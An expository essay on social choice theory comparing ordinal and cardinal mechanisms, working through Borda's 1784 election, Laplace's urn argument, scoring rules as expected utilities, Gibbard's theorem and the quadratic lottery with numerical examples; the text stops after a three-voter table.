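# Ordinal mechanisms and cardinal utilities: what rankings reveal, what they lose, and what they let people check

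## Rankings, utilities and what each can tell a decision maker

Groups often have to choose one option for everybody, as in an election, or divide things among their members, as when a city assigns children to schools. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Mechanism design studies how to make such decisions when people may misreport their preferences if they benefit from doing so. In both fields, whoever designs a rule must decide what to ask people. An ordinal mechanism uses only the participants' rankings of the options. A cardinal mechanism can also take into account how strongly participants prefer one option to another.

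Voting theory usually starts from rankings, while fair division, the study of how to split goods fairly among people, usually starts from numerical utilities. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that these numbers may be more detailed than people's actual preferences. Someone can sensibly prefer chocolate to strawberries and strawberries to potatoes without being able to value them at 20, 8 and 2.

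### Rankings and utilities

A ranking is a complete and transitive ordering of the options. Complete means that the person can compare any two options (a tie counts), and transitive means that someone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, also likes C at least as much as A. Philosophers dispute both requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a hard case for completeness, in which a person must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". A person who would swap A for B, and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will pay to get A back and end up where they began with less money.

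Any ranking of finitely many options can be written as numbers, with higher numbers for better options. But these numbers convey only the order, so arithmetic on them easily goes wrong. For example, if two options are numbered 2 and 4 and another two are numbered 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but now the second pair has the higher average, 5 against 3.

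Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using choices among lotteries to get numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. Suppose a person ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, the average value of the lottery. This number is called Bangkok's utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, such a set of numbers always exists, and the person always chooses the lottery with the highest average, or expected, utility. One condition is that a lottery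 with suitable odds can match any option between a better and a worse one. The other is that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which of them the person prefers.

The 0 and the 1 in the holiday example were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the new numbers (four times the old ones, plus one) would describe exactly the same choices. Temperature scales work the same way, since the zero and the size of a degree are conventions but ratios between differences are not. Endriss divides 20 by 8 to describe the preference for chocolate over potatoes as 2.5 times as intense as that for strawberries over potatoes, but the ratio that does not depend on where the zero lies is 18 to 6, or 3.

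Many utility functions can produce the same ranking, and together they are called its consistent utilities. If a ranking puts a first, b second and c third, and we set the utility of a to 1 and of c to 0, then the utility of b can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Borda points fall by the same amount from each rank to the next, so using them as utilities puts b at exactly one half on this scale.

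### Adding utilities across people

Researchers in this field often judge a decision by its welfare, the sum of the participants' utilities. The arbitrary zeros don't affect which option has the highest welfare, since moving one person's zero adds the same amount to every option's total. The arbitrary units can affect it, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten makes that person's preferences count ten times as much, and nothing in anyone's choices reveals which unit is right. Two people may have the same preferences over all lotteries on Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options.

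The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Amartya Sen's later reply that whether to use such comparisons depends on the purpose. Rankings may be all that a voting method should use, but a planner judging how well off people are may be justified in comparing their welfare too.

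In practice researchers put utilities on a common scale by convention. One convention gives each person's best option 1 and the worst 0. Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan, apparently on the strength of a conversation, according to *Fair Utilitarianism*. Adding up utilities on this scale has the name relative utilitarianism. Another convention, common among computer scientists, makes each person's values sum to 1. That fixes only the unit, so the zero has to come from somewhere else, such as the worst option or the value of receiving nothing. The choice between the two conventions can change the winner. Here are two people and four options:

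| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best 1, worst 0* | | | | |
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1 | **1.15** | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| *Values summing to 1* | | | | |
| Person 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sum | **0.80** | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Person 2 likes several options fairly well, and the second convention divides a fixed total among all of them, so Person 2 has less influence on b.

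Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons researchers give for putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. This resembles one person, one vote. It also stops a person from receiving every item by reporting enormous values for all of them. Aziz calls a third reason "somewhat 'self-serving'": without some limit on utilities, theorists could prove hardly any guarantee about welfare. Aziz then offers a justification that should satisfy even someone who shares Arrow's view. Suppose that an outcome achieves at least half of the maximum welfare on the common scale. Then no other outcome could give everyone at least twice as much utility and someone more than twice as much, because total welfare would then exceed the maximum. This conclusion holds whatever unit each person's utility is measured in.

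Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when a common unit of utility is more than a convention. They start with a good, much like money, of which one more unit raises everyone's utility by the same amount, so it can serve as a yardstick outside any one person's preferences. They then generalise to abstract yardsticks, defined as ways of changing the state of society step by step, and show that relative utilitarianism, the Nash criterion (which multiplies utilities instead of adding them), and the plain sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities differ only in the unit. The theory narrows the choice of unit, but where several would serve, the choice must rest on economic or moral considerations. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the resulting numbers measure anyone's actual happiness.

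### Comparing lotteries with only a ranking

Many ordinal mechanisms use chance, for instance to break ties between people with equal claims. A participant then faces a lottery over outcomes, and a ranking of the outcomes only sometimes settles which lottery is better. It does when one lottery stochastically dominates the other, which means that for every k it gives at least as high a chance of one of the top k options. Suppose that someone ranks a above b above c, and write a lottery as its chances of a, b and c in that order. Then (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) stochastically dominates (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), because it gives a higher chance of a (0.5 against 0.4) and a higher chance of a or b (0.8 against 0.7).

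Neither of the lotteries (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) dominates the other, because the first gives a lower chance of a, 0.5 against 0.6, but a higher chance of a or b, 0.8 against 0.6. If a is worth 1, c is worth 0 and b is worth some number v in between, the expected utilities are 0.5 + 0.3v and 0.6. The first lottery is better for the person if v is more than 1/3, and the second is better if v is less. The person's ranking doesn't include v, so it can't determine which lottery is better.

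Dominance and consistent utilities fit together exactly. One lottery dominates another if and only if it is at least as good under every consistent utility function. To see why, write the expected utility of a lottery as

u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] × (chance of a or b) + [u(a) − u(b)] × (chance of a).

Consistency with the ranking requires only that both brackets be positive. A lottery with at least as high a chance of a, and at least as high a chance of a or b, is therefore at least as good overall. The converse follows from two extreme cases that Carroll (2018) uses in a proof in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*. Expected utility depends almost entirely on the chance of a if b is worth a tiny amount ε, and almost entirely on the chance of a or b if b is worth 1 − ε. A lottery that is worse on either chance therefore has lower expected utility under one of these two utility functions,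 once ε is small enough.

### Why ask only for rankings

A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For an ordinal mechanism, this means that the lottery a participant gets from the true ranking must stochastically dominate the lottery from any false one. By the equivalence above, truth-telling is then best under every utility function consistent with the ranking, so the designer never has to find out which one the participant has. This is one of the standard arguments for asking only for rankings. Another is that rankings contain no numbers and so need no common scale. The most common argument is simplicity. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, note that preferences over lotteries are often difficult to obtain, which is why real systems that hand out goods by lottery usually rely on rankings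 of the sure outcomes. Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013), in *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, likewise consider people who can compare outcomes but cannot put precise values on them.

However, rankings do not show how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, with each voter's best option worth 1 and worst worth 0. If the three voters value b at 0.9, the totals are 4.7 for b and 3 for a. If they value b at 0.1, the totals are 2.3 for b and 3 for a. Option c cannot reach 2 in either case. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule that uses only rankings and elects a single winner must miss the option with the highest total in at least one of them.

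Rankings can fall short even when the decision maker does not care about intensity at all. Carroll's example has a single participant, who has one of three possible rankings of four outcomes:

- With a, d, b, c, the planner wants to give an even chance of a or d.
- With b, c, a, d, the planner wants to give an even chance of b or c.
- With a, b, c, d, either lottery will do.

The planner can let the person choose between the two lotteries. This is a cardinal mechanism, although nobody reports a number, because a person with the ranking a, b, c, d will choose according to how far apart the outcomes are. No ordinal mechanism can achieve the same result, because it would have to assign one fixed lottery to the ranking a, b, c, d. If that is the lottery over a and d, someone who finds a, b and c nearly equal and d dreadful will report b, c, a, d instead. If it is the lottery over b and c, someone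 who cares only about a will report a, d, b, c. Carroll also finds conditions under which a planner loses nothing by asking only for rankings.

### Four things to check

People who call a rule "verifiable" or "transparent" may mean that a report is true, that truth-telling is optimal, that the outcome is fair or efficient, or that the organisers followed the announced rule. The case for rankings is different for each of these meanings.

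Nobody can observe a participant's preferences directly, so no rule makes a report itself verifiable. Rankings are slightly easier to test because they commit a person to less. If someone chooses b when a is also available, that is evidence against a ranking that puts a first. A claim that b is worth exactly 3/4 can only be tested with choices among lotteries, and the person may not know the exact value. Carroll treats such uncertainty about the intensity of one's own preferences as normal.

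Whether truth-telling is optimal depends on the rule, and rankings make this much easier to check. With three options there are six strict rankings, so two participants can submit 36 combinations. In each combination, each participant has five possible lies, which makes 360 comparisons of one lottery with another. Each requires comparing two probabilities, that of getting the participant's top option and that of getting one of their top two. A computer can check them all, and so can a person by hand. A cardinal mechanism has infinitely many possible reports, so a proof needs a general argument, which is easy in Carroll's choice between two lotteries. Group strategy-proofness is a stricter requirement, under which no set of participants can gain by misreporting together. Pycia and Ünver (2025), in *Ordinal Simplicity in Discrete Mechanism Design*, show that in the settings without payments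 that they study, every mechanism that meets this requirement is ordinal.

Whether rankings are enough to judge fairness and efficiency depends on the standard. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Rankings of the outcomes are enough to check this, as Endriss notes, without measuring how strong preferences are or comparing one person with another. But the standard is weak, since giving everything to one person who always wants more is Pareto efficient. Rankings are seldom enough to tell whether an outcome has the highest welfare, as the five voters showed. Other standards fall between these two because they consider every utility function consistent with the rankings. For example, an allocation is necessarily fair if it is fair under all of those functions.

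An auditor can check that the organisers followed the announced rule without knowing whether participants told the truth. With every report, the rule and a record of any random draws, the auditor can run the procedure again and compare the results. This works as well for numbers as for rankings. Participants, however, usually see little more than their own report and result. Pycia and Ünver (2024) prove in *Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* that a strategy-proof mechanism that is simple to audit must be ordinal, meaning that it uses only rankings.

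## Borda's election: reading equal steps of merit into a ranking

Ordinary voting, in which each elector names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, can elect someone whom most electors like least. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda (1784), in *On elections by ballot*, gave an example with 21 electors and three candidates:

| Electors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
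| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins an ordinary vote with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. Yet 13 of the 21 electors prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. He proposed a scoring rule, which gives each rank a fixed number of points and adds them up. Each elector ranks all the candidates, and a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1. A then has 8 × 3 + 13 × 1 = 37 points, B has 42 and C has 47, so the order of the three candidates reverses.

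The memoir appeared in 1784 in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, with a note that Borda had already presented its ideas on 16 June 1770. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found any trace of a 1770 memoir. Borda read the published memoir to the Academy on 21 July 1784, a week after the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and the Academy's permanent secretary, had announced a book on voting.

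### Why the steps should be equal

Borda had to explain why the points should be 3, 2 and 1 and not, say, 5, 2 and 1. If an elector ranks A first, B second and C third, B's merit in that elector's opinion could lie anywhere between C's and A's. Borda saw no reason to place it nearer to one than to the other, so he counted A's superiority over B as equal to B's over C. He added that, because the electors are equals, a given rank must stand for the same merit on every ballot. If third place stands for merit a and each step up adds b, second place stands for a + b and first place for a + 2b. The values of a and b don't affect the result, so Borda set both to 1.

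Borda wrote about merit, not utility, but his argument still assigns each elector evenly spaced utilities, out of all those consistent with the ballot. Treating the electors as equals gives all their utilities the same unit. Arrow later called this kind of comparison between people meaningless. Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) observe in *Balancing democracy* that scoring rules in general imply a restricted form of comparable utilities.

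The winner can depend on using the same unit for every voter. Suppose A's eight supporters care m times as much about the result as everyone else, and their points are multiplied by m. With 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 0 for third (which always elect the same candidate as 3, 2 and 1), A's total is 8m and C's is 9.5 + 3.5m. A overtakes C once m exceeds 19/9, or about 2.1.

Borda also gave a derivation that seems to avoid utilities but still assumes equal steps. It holds a separate election between each pair of candidates and adds up the votes each candidate gets. A gets 8 votes against B and 8 against C, 16 in all, while B gets 21 and C gets 26. Each total is 21 less than the candidate's points, one for each elector, because a candidate's points on a ballot are one more than the number of rivals ranked below. Barnett (2020), in *The French Connection*, an article published by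 the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), suggests that Borda may have included this version to meet resistance, since nobody disputes how to count a vote between two candidates. The equal steps come from adding up the pairwise votes. An elector who ranks A, C, B gives A two votes, C one and B none, so a lead of two places counts exactly twice as much as a lead of one.

Borda then asked what share of first places guarantees that the winner of an ordinary vote also wins on points. In the worst case, everyone who doesn't put this candidate first puts them last, while a single rival takes all the other first places and comes second on the remaining ballots. The leader then needs more than two thirds of the first places with three candidates, and more than three quarters with four, so a candidate whom 60% of electors put first can lose on points. If there are at least as many candidates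 as electors, only unanimity guarantees a win. The Academy noted in its summary of the memoir that Polish law required unanimity to elect a king.

### Condorcet's objection

According to Brian, Condorcet wrote that summary, which describes Borda's observations as "very important and absolutely new". Elsewhere Condorcet dismissed Borda's approach as "physicaille", a sort of crude physics. Borda measured and added up quantities, while Condorcet wanted to know how likely a vote was to reach the truth.

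In an 1801 report on the Academy's voting system, the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou repeated Condorcet's criticisms of the points themselves. According to the MAA article, Daunou complained that two candidates' scores depend on how many others are standing and where electors rank those others, though neither affects which of the two an elector prefers.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 45 rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x beats y by 245 to 210, although a majority prefers y to x. If the 45 voters move z to the bottom, ranking x, y, z, then y beats x by 255 to 245, even though no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

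Maskin defends this behaviour because the position of z is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers x to y. Suppose an outsider initially cannot tell the three options apart, so any three utilities are equally likely to belong to them in any order. For any three utility levels r > t > s, the gap between x and y is r − s if the voter ranks z between them, but only r − t if the voter ranks z below both. The average gap is therefore larger when z lies in between. Maskin notes that the outsider can make no other inference of this kind without knowing more about the distribution of utilities. This inference does not determine how much larger the gap is, or whether a step at the top of a ballot is as large as a step at the bottom.

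To get Borda's points, Maskin adds the axiom that society's ranking of x and y may depend only on which of them each voter prefers and how many options the voter places between them. Only Borda's rule satisfies this axiom along with some mild conditions, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. The axiom already contains much of the principle of equal steps, since it rules out giving a step near the top more weight than one near the bottom.

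Nitzan and Nitzan compare majority rule with Borda's rule by what each gives up when they disagree about a pair of options. Majority rule gives up a lead in Borda points, measured as a share of the higher score, and Borda's rule gives up a lead in votes, measured as a share of the majority. Their simulations favour majority rule. However, the first share depends on how many points last place earns, which is arbitrary. In Maskin's example, majority rule gives up 35 of 145 points (24%) if last place earns 0, but 35 of 245 (14%) if it earns 1. Borda's rule gives up 10 of 55 votes (18%) either way, so the comparison favours Borda's rule in the first case and majority rule in the second, although both sets of points elect the same candidate.

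Daunou's criticism carried some weight because he had recommended Borda's method to the Academy, which adopted it in 1795 for electing members. The National Institute, which replaced the royal academies that year, was using the method when Napoleon Bonaparte became a member. Bonaparte asked for the review in March 1800, while he was president of the Institute. After Daunou's report, the Institute kept Borda's method for some elections and used other methods for the rest. A short online biography, *Jean-Charles de Borda*, follows a 1919 life of Borda and gives different dates, with adoption around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98) and abandonment by year VIII (1799–1800).

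### Laplace's urns

Pierre-Simon Laplace replaced Borda's appeal to having "no reason" with a calculation in *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*, a lecture whose printed text includes data up to 1809. He imagines that each elector has an urn holding a vast number of balls and gives each candidate balls in proportion to merit. The assembly prefers the candidate with the most balls in total. A ballot shows only that each candidate has more balls than the next one down. Laplace therefore treats every set of numbers that fits the ballot as equally possible, and gives each rank the average number of balls it receives across those sets.

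Suppose merit is a whole number from 1 to 5 and an elector ranks three candidates without ties. Their merits can form ten sets, from 1, 2, 3 up to 3, 4, 5. Over these ten sets, the highest merit averages 4.5, the middle one 3 and the lowest 1.5, which gives the same 3 : 2 : 1 proportion as Borda's points. The averages are also in the proportion of Borda's points for any number of candidates if the scale is very fine.

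Laplace also found that Borda's points are wrong when an assembly chooses between propositions, only one of which can be true. Each member divides a fixed number of balls among the propositions according to how probable each seems, which is the convention that makes each person's values sum to 1. If a member ranks three propositions, the average shares over all divisions that match the ranking are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The step from second place to first is twice as large as the step from third to second, so on a scale from 0 to 1 second place is worth only 1/3 of a point.

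### Points as expected utilities

In *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (2011), Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer prove a general version of this result. They assume that each voter's utility for each option is an independent draw from one probability distribution, with all utilities on a common scale. Under these assumptions, the ordinal rule that picks the option with the highest expected welfare for every set of ballots is always a scoring rule. It gives each rank points equal to the expected utility of the option a voter places there.

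The derivation is short. Suppose there are k options, sort one voter's k draws from lowest to highest, and write E(t) for the expected value of the t-th lowest. All the draws come independently from the same distribution, so every assignment of the sorted values to the options is equally likely. An option that the voter ranks t-th from the bottom therefore has expected utility E(t). The other voters' ballots carry no information about this voter's utilities, because the draws are independent across voters too. If n(t) voters place an option t-th from the bottom, its expected welfare is

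n(1)E(1) + n(2)E(2) + … + n(k)E(k).

This is the total score under a rule that gives E(t) points for position t. Subtracting E(1) from each E(t) and dividing by E(k) − E(1) puts the points on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaling doesn't change the winner, because every option appears once on every ballot. No other ordinal rule has higher expected welfare, because this one picks the option with the highest expected welfare for each set of ballots.

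The sizes of the steps depend on the density of the distribution, the curve whose height shows how common each level of utility is. If we know the utilities of two options that are two places apart on a ballot, the utility of the option between them is a random draw from the part of the distribution between those two values. If the density is flat, as in a uniform distribution, this middle utility lies on average halfway between the other two, so the steps are equal on average, as Borda claimed. If the density falls, low values are more common than high ones and the middle utility lies on average below the halfway point. The steps then grow towards the top of the ballot, and the best points favour first places, as ordinary voting does. If the density rises, the largest steps are at the bottom, and the best rule moves towards negative voting, in which each voter only votes against their least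 preferred option.

Equal steps can also fail under a symmetric distribution. With three options, any symmetric distribution puts the middle one halfway on average. But with five options and a bell curve, the best points are about 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.29 and 0, while Borda's are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Most utilities lie near the middle of a bell curve, so second, third and fourth place are closer together than Borda's points put them.

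Not knowing how merit is distributed is a poor reason to assume it is uniform. If merit is uniform between 0 and 1, its square is not, and ignorance would equally justify assuming that the square is uniform. The choice affects the scores. With three candidates, where first place earns 1 point and last place 0, uniform merit gives second place 1/2. If an elector's utility is the square of that merit, second place should earn 2/5, and if it is the square root, 4/7. Borda's argument therefore needs a reason to assume that utility is uniform on one of these scales rather than another.

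### Borda's ballots with other utilities

Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place w and third place 0, where w lies between 0 and 1. On Borda's 21 ballots, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 + 7w and C gets 6 + 14w. All three tie at 8 points when w = 1/7. Below that value the order is A, B, C, and above it the order is C, B, A. So C wins even with unequal steps, as long as second place earns more than 1/7 of a point.

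The uniform distribution gives w = 1/2. In an exponential distribution, where the density falls by the same proportion for each unit of utility, the three sorted draws average 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6 of the mean, so w = 1/3. These averages are in the same ratio as Laplace's shares for contradictory propositions.

Even more uneven utilities can follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds u is 1/uˢ for any u above 1. The smaller the shape s, the more of the total value belongs to a few very high draws. The lowest of three draws averages 3s/(3s − 1). The other two behave like fresh Pareto draws that start from the lowest one, so the middle draw is on average 2s/(2s − 1) times the lowest. By the same reasoning the highest is on average s/(s − 1) times the middle one. Putting these averages into the formula for the points gives

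w = (s − 1)/(3s − 1).

| Distribution of utilities | w | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density rising in a straight line from 0 | 4/7 | 8 | 11 | **14** |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 8 | 10.5 | **13** |
| Exponential | 1/3 | 8 | 9.33 | **10.67** |
| Pareto, s = 3 | 1/4 | 8 | 8.75 | **9.5** |
| Pareto, s = 1.5 | 1/7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pareto, s = 1.16 | 0.065 | **8** | 7.45 | 6.90 |

At s = 1.5 the top fifth of draws holds about 58% of the total value, and at s = 1.16 about 80%. So A deserves to win only if a typical voter values one candidate far above the other two, which the voter values almost equally. Some electorates may be like that, for instance if each voter cares about one issue and only one candidate takes the voter's side. But Borda's verdict against A holds under a wide range of assumptions.

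Apesteguia and colleagues also replace welfare with two other aims. Maximin judges an option by the utility of its worst-off voter, and maximax by that of its best-off voter. The best rules for these aims are generally not scoring rules, but scoring rules are best if exponential distributions replace the true distributions of the sorted draws. With this approximation, for three options and uniform utilities, w rises to 3/4 under maximin and falls to 1/4 under maximax, and C wins Borda's election in both cases. The maximin points depend on the ratio between expected utilities, not only on their differences, so maximin requires voters' utilities to share a zero as well as a unit.

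### Testing the assumptions

Under the theorem, the best points stay the same even if some voters' utilities are on a larger scale than others', as long as the scale is unrelated to how voters rank the options. They are no longer best when the voters with the strongest feelings mostly support the same candidate, as when A's eight supporters cared more than twice as much as the rest.

Independence between options fails more easily, because some options resemble each other. Suppose Borda's election has two more candidates, D and E, who are slightly worse copies of A, so every elector ranks them directly below A, in that order. With 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the five ranks, A gets 58 points, C gets 52 and B gets 47. A now wins, although A still loses to B and to C by 13 votes to 8. D and E widen A's lead over B and C on the eight ballots that rank A first, although no one's opinion of A, B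 or C has changed. If utilities were independent draws, an elector would place A, D and E together in this order only one time in 20, and all 21 electors would do so one time in 20²¹. The ballots are therefore strong evidence against the assumption. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls Borda's rule implausibly sensitive to adding such "clones" or options that everybody finds worse than another, and proposes weights that depend on the preferences people report.

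Correlated preferences seem to do less damage when there are no deliberate copies of candidates. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found Borda's rule markedly more effective than ordinary voting at representing voters' preferences when there are three or more candidates. Apesteguia and colleagues credit Weber with showing that, for uniform utilities, Borda's is the best scoring rule in the limit. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, dropped the assumption that preferences are independent and simulated voters and candidates as points in space, where voters prefer closer candidates. Borda's rule still did well at electing candidates who would beat every rival one to one and at achieving high welfare, while ordinary voting did badly.

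Finally, the theorem assumes honest ballots. In Maskin's example, if the 45 voters' true ranking is x, y, z, they can make x win by ranking y last. Their ballots then look the same as those of voters who strongly prefer x to y. Borda reportedly replied to this kind of objection, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Laplace expected electors to rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last, which greatly helps mediocre candidates, so he judged the method inferior to the ones in common use.

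## Ballots that ask how much a voter cares

A ballot with numerical scores depends on honest voters even more than Borda's scheme does. Suppose a committee must choose one of three options and cannot use payments. Each member scores every option from 0 to 1, with 1 for the best and 0 for the worst, and the option with the highest total wins. This method, range voting, always picks the option with the highest welfare if the scores are the members' true utilities on that scale. But a member who values the middle option at 0.6 can, without penalty, score it 0 to help their favourite or 1 to keep the worst option out.

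With only two options, no rule can use reports of how strongly voters feel and also give voters a reason to report truthfully. Everyone who prefers *a*, however mildly, wants *a* to have the highest possible chance of winning, so if reporting strong feelings raised that chance, every supporter of *a* would report them. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim 2013) summarises two results on this case. Schmitz and Tröger proved that majority rule is the best of all rules that treat voters alike and options alike, provided that neither the voters nor the options differ in advance. Azrieli and Kim proved that no rule that gives voters a reason to be truthful can outperform the best ordinal rules.

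With a third option, a voting rule can reveal something about the strength of voters' preferences by offering them a trade. Someone who likes b almost as much as a will accept a lower chance of a in return for a lower chance of c, while someone who cares only about a will refuse. These chances can come from a lottery or from each voter's uncertainty about how the others will vote.

### Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance

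Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that collect strict rankings and give each option a probability of winning. Three such rules are strategy-proof:

- Draw one ballot at random and elect the option at the top of it.
- Draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

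Gibbard called these examples unattractive, then proved that every strategy-proof rule based on strict rankings is much like them. Every such rule is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of unilateral rules, in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and duple rules, in which only two fixed options can ever win.

Stochastic dominance explains why strategy-proofness is so restrictive. Suppose a voter changes a ballot from a, b, c to a, c, b. If the chance of a differed between the two ballots, someone who cared almost only about a would submit whichever ballot gave a the higher chance, whatever their true order of b and c. So the chance of a must stay the same, and the swap can only move probability from b, which falls, to c, which rises. The same argument applies to every swap of neighbours on every ballot, which severely limits how a rule can respond to voters' rankings.

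Many of these mixtures sometimes elect an option that every voter ranks below another one. A majority vote between two random options does so if everyone prefers some third option to both. Gibbard showed that with at least three options, the only strategy-proof rule that never does this is random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the one whose favourite wins. But random dictatorship can choose a lottery when everyone would prefer another one. Suppose that two voters value a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0 and at 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing one of their ballots with equal chance gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, while electing b would give each of them 0.9. If a strategy-proof rule must never choose a lottery that everyone likes less than another, the same voter must always decide.

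Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover ballots on which voters can rank options equally. For example, a rule could let a second voter choose among a dictator's favorite options, and such a rule is neither unilateral nor duple. But any strategy-proof rule with such ballots must still match one of Gibbard's mixtures whenever nobody is indifferent. He judged all of these mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

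### The quadratic lottery

The theorem leaves open what a strategy-proof rule can do with numbers. Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed lotteries that give a single person a reason to reveal their exact utilities. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, turned one of these, the quadratic lottery, into a voting rule for three options. The rule draws one voter at random. If this voter reports that the middle option is worth x, on a scale with the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, the options win with these chances:

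| Report | Best: (4 − x²)/6 | Middle: (1 + 2x)/6 | Worst: (1 − x)²/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| x = 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

To see why the truth is the best report, suppose that the middle option is really worth v. The voter's expected utility from reporting x is

(4 − x²)/6 + v(1 + 2x)/6 = (4 + v + v²)/6 − (v − x)²/6.

Only the last term depends on x, and it is smallest when x = v. Misreporting the order of the options doesn't help either, because for every x the chances fall from the best option to the worst.

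Under the quadratic lottery, a voter does best by reporting v truthfully. Raising the report slightly from x moves probability to the middle option from the best and worst options, in the proportion x to 1 − x. By the definition of utility, a voter with v = x is indifferent to this exchange. A voter with a higher v gains by raising the report, and a voter with a lower v gains by reducing it.

The incentive to report v accurately is weak, however. A selected voter who misstates v by 0.1 loses 0.01/6, or about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a committee of ten, each member has a one in ten chance of selection, so the expected loss is about 0.00017. Members who find it tiring to work out their utilities lose very little by guessing.

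### How much welfare truthful rules can guarantee

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure a rule by its welfare ratio. They divide the expected welfare under the rule by the welfare of the best option, and take the lowest value over all possible utilities, with each voter's best option at 1 and worst at 0. Honest range voting would score 1. For three options and many voters, the known results for strategy-proof rules are:

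| Rule | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|
| Pick an option at random, ignoring the ballots | 0.333 |
| Elect the favourite on a random ballot | 0.5 |
| Hold a majority vote between two random options | 0.5 |
| Best ordinal rule that uses one random ballot | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best ordinal rule | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Quadratic lottery | 0.618 |
| Quadratic lottery (71%) mixed with random favourite (29%) | above 0.660 |
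| Best rule of any kind | below 0.94 |

The mixture in the second-last row uses the quadratic lottery 71% of the time and random favourite 29% of the time. It takes into account how much voters care, and it beats every strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings. Two electorates show why. In the first, half the voters rank a first and half rank c first, but all of them value b at almost 1. Random favourite never elects b and achieves only half the possible welfare, while the quadratic lottery elects b half the time and achieves three quarters. In the second, 74.5% of voters care only about a, and the rest split evenly between those who care only about b and those who care only about c. The quadratic lottery elects a only 54% of the time and achieves 0.618 of the possible welfare, its worst case, while random favourite achieves 0.789. The mixture achieves about 0.68 in the first electorate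 and 0.67 in the second.

Rankings don't show how much voters care, so an ordinal rule has to give candidates the same chances in both electorates. The best ordinal rule that uses one ballot compromises by electing that voter's favourite about 74% of the time and their second choice about 26%.

The limit of 0.94 applies even to rules that use the numbers on every ballot. The proof needs only three voters:

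| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | **2.3** | 2 | 1 |

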